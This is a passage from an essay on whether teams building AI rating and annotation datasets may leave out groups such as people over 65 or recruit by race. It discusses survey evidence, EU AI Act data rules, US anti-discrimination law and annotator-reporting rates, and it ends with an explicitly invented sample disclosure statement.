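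People in the groups concerned have mixed views about others using their data. *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology* (Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 people, 38 of whom identified as Black. If they had given consent, 36 were comfortable with or indifferent to researchers using their data, but 31 were uncomfortable with companies using it. Without consent, 46 were uncomfortable with researchers using it and 51 with companies using it. The most common condition for feeling comfortable, chosen by 51 people, was that an organisation be open about how it collects and analyses the data and what comes of it.

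The survey is small, and its respondents came through a community organisation that works on data equity, so they had probably thought about misuse more than most people. Nobody in it was over 44, so it provides no evidence about older Black adults, who are among the people a team is most likely to be looking for.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding. It asked people whether they would share data under a method that lets several organisations compute a result together without seeing each other's records. When the purpose was to develop and evaluate hiring software, the average acceptance score was 81.0% for non-white participants and 76.9% for white ones. The offers were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when really asked for their details. Still, many people who worry about companies holding their data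 seem willing to help check for discrimination if the safeguards are good.

The simplest reply to the Atlanta case is that the aim was reasonable and the harm came from how the workers recruited people. The Howard University project also collected data from Black Americans for Google, but it explained the work at public events and kept ownership of the recordings. A team that leaves a group out to protect it also makes the decision for everyone in the group. Most people surveyed by Al-Haque and colleagues wanted conditions on data collection, which one called "a necessary evil" that can help unlock funding for vulnerable groups.

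Better recognition of African American English could help a Black patient dictate a message to a doctor, but it could also help a prison or police force search recorded calls. The people who gave their voices can consent to that risk for themselves but not for everyone who speaks as they do. I think this is the strongest argument against inclusion, and a community board only partly answers it because members of a group often disagree. The concern is serious for data used to identify faces or voices, but slight for ratings of whether a chatbot's travel advice is rude.

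Collecting test data without training data reduces the risk of improving surveillance, because nobody trains on the recordings. A few hundred test recordings can still show that a speech recogniser fails on older Black speakers, which may be reason enough not to use it in a clinic. But the recogniser will keep failing on these speakers until someone collects training data too.

*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) warns that money can pressure people in economic need into taking part. Of the 73 studies with participants that it examined, 38 reported paying them, usually between $5 and $100, and 30 didn't mention pay. Keeping rewards low doesn't make a poor person's choice any freer, and it leaves them poorer. It is better to pay properly, keep the risks of the task small, and let people withdraw their data afterwards without losing the money.

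### The EU's rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act requires representative data for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits, but this requirement did not yet apply in December 2026. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the main rule, which is that data for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out "sufficiently" and "as far as possible", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

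Whether a dataset can leave out a group depends on the system's purpose. A hiring tool developed without data from people over 75 might be acceptable, since few of them apply for jobs. The same gap would be very hard to defend in a tool that assesses requests for home care.

It is unclear whether the annotators must also be representative. The Act's introductory text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that datasets "including the labels" should be sufficiently representative. This could refer to who does the labelling, or only to which people and cases the labelled data covers. The technical standards that might settle this are late.

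That delay was one reason lawmakers gave for amending the Act. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in late July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act training data* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring.

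The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there. Article 2(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems made solely for scientific research. A university that publishes a dataset therefore probably has no duty under Article 10, while a company that builds a hiring tool from the same data does, so the company has a reason to ask the university which groups are missing from the data.

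Developers need to know people's race to look for racial bias, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Omnibus widened an exception that had covered only providers of high-risk systems. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers of any AI system or model may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that lawmakers restored this test after the Commission proposed a looser one. According to the EU's recitals, the exception should apply before the high-risk rules so that developers can prepare.

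To meet the conditions, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, share the data with nobody else, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An internal test set can meet these conditions, but a public dataset that lists each annotator's race cannot, so its makers would need a different legal ground, most likely each person's explicit consent. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a allows bias checks but does not require them.

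Age is not among the sensitive categories, so these restrictions give a European team no excuse for leaving out people over 65.

### Paid tasks open to one race in the United States

US federal law makes it easier to reserve places by age than by race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects employees aged 40 or over, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that it doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Crowdworkers usually count as independent contractors, whom the Act doesn't cover, so the Act probably also permits a team to exclude people over 65. Some state laws are stricter.

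Race is harder because of Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866. It gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, covers independent contractors, and has no exemption for small organisations. The Supreme Court held in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976) that it protects white people too. A paid task looks very much like a contract, so someone turned away because of race might have a claim.

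The closest recent case concerned the Fearless Fund's contest, which offered $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. In June 2024 a federal appeals court held, two to one, that the contest probably violated Section 1981. The court treated the contest rules as a contract and rejected the fund's argument that its choice of winners was protected speech. The ruling was preliminary and binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The fund closed the contest in a settlement that September.

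A dataset builder has arguments that the Fearless Fund lacked. The speakers' race may be part of what the data is about, as it is in a collection of African American English. In *Claybrooks v. American Broadcasting Companies* (2012), a federal court in Tennessee held that the First Amendment protects a producer's choice of cast, and dismissed a Section 1981 claim over the casting of *The Bachelor*. Researchers also routinely recruit by race, and since 1993 US law has required federally funded clinical research to include minorities. But no court seems to have decided whether any of these arguments protects a paid data task, and a company tuning a commercial chatbot would have a weaker case than a university studying dialect.

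A study open to everyone, with quotas for several groups, is probably legally safer than a task that admits only one race, although it still turns people away by race once a quota fills. A requirement tied to the task is safer still. For example, a team that needs African American English can recruit people of any race who grew up speaking it, and the speech evidence suggests that this is a better criterion than race. Teams with federal money have particular reason to be careful, because an executive order of January 2025 told agencies to make grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law.

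### Whether a narrow claim stays with the data

The best argument for leaving a group out is that the team can limit its claim to the groups it recruited. Adding 12 people over 65 to a study of younger adults so that its title can say "US adults" would make the study worse. The argument is weaker for a product, because a chatbot trained on younger people's preferences will still answer older people, and stating the limitation in a paper doesn't help them.

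It also assumes that later users will learn what the claim was, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main language-processing conferences and in one journal. The study used a language model to record which details each paper gave. On 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model agreed with the settled answers about as well as two human coders agreed with each other.

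Papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks, but annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0%. Across both periods in the table, they reported annotators' gender for 6.2% of tasks, age for 5.4% and country of origin for 2.2%.

| Detail reported | Tasks, 2018–21 | Tasks, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
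| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The education figures are too high, because the model counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. The rates for age and gender are among the more reliable, since the model and the human coders rarely disagreed about them. The search for papers used words such as "annotator", which may favour papers that cover annotation carefully, so the true rates could be lower still.

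Many of these tasks, such as marking the grammar of a sentence, give little reason to report annotators' ages, but papers also omit ages for most of the tasks where age is most likely to matter. In the later period, 423 tasks concerned subjective or social language, such as hate speech and humour, and papers gave ages for only 138 tasks of any kind. Even if all 138 were among the 423, two-thirds of the 423 would have no ages.

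In 2022 the field introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about annotation. Reporting had been improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards, so the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than papers that built a dataset, which matters because such evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

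Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded 26 details, but not race or whether papers named the groups they had left out, so nobody can tell from their data how often papers report either. They warn that calls for more reporting shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. That is a fair concern about race or politics, but a team can state that it recruited nobody over 65 without revealing any individual contributor's details.

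*CrowdWorkSheets* offers a fuller list, with 25 questions that cover a dataset from task design to release. Among other things, they address whether the team used demographics to select annotators, whether the communities a model might affect are represented, whether the platform met the team's requirements, how much annotators earned, how individual answers became final labels, and whether people can withdraw their data later. In a worked example about toxic tweets, an imaginary team makes sure that at least 10% of its annotators are over 65, but sets no minimum by race because its annotators come from several regions.

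None of the 25 questions is directly about which groups the team left out and why. A team could answer all of them accurately and still leave readers to infer that no participant was over 65.

### A sample disclosure statement

This statement is for an imaginary dataset, and all the counts and costs in it are invented.

> This dataset contains 24,000 ratings of how offensive 400 chatbot replies are, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters were 600 US adults aged 18 to 64, half of them Black, whom we recruited on Prolific in October 2026. We left out people aged 65 or over, who are about 22% of US adults, because of the cost, and we had no evidence that their ratings would be the same. We wanted 300 of them, half of them Black, but Prolific listed 410 who were eligible, 23 of them Black, and we expected about a quarter to take part. A survey panel quoted $9,000 to recruit the 300, and we had spent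 about $6,900 on everyone else. Earlier research found that people over 60 rated comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. If people over 65 would have rated these replies 0.4 points higher than our raters, the average for all US adults would be about 0.09 points above our weighted average. The difference could be larger for particular replies, and we can't say which. The data shouldn't be used to decide whether a chatbot is acceptable to older people, and the ratings of people aged 40 to 64 shouldn't be assumed to stand in for theirs. Any model trained on the data should be tested with people over 65 before they use it. We will share our instructions and screening questions with anyone who wants to collect the missing ratings.
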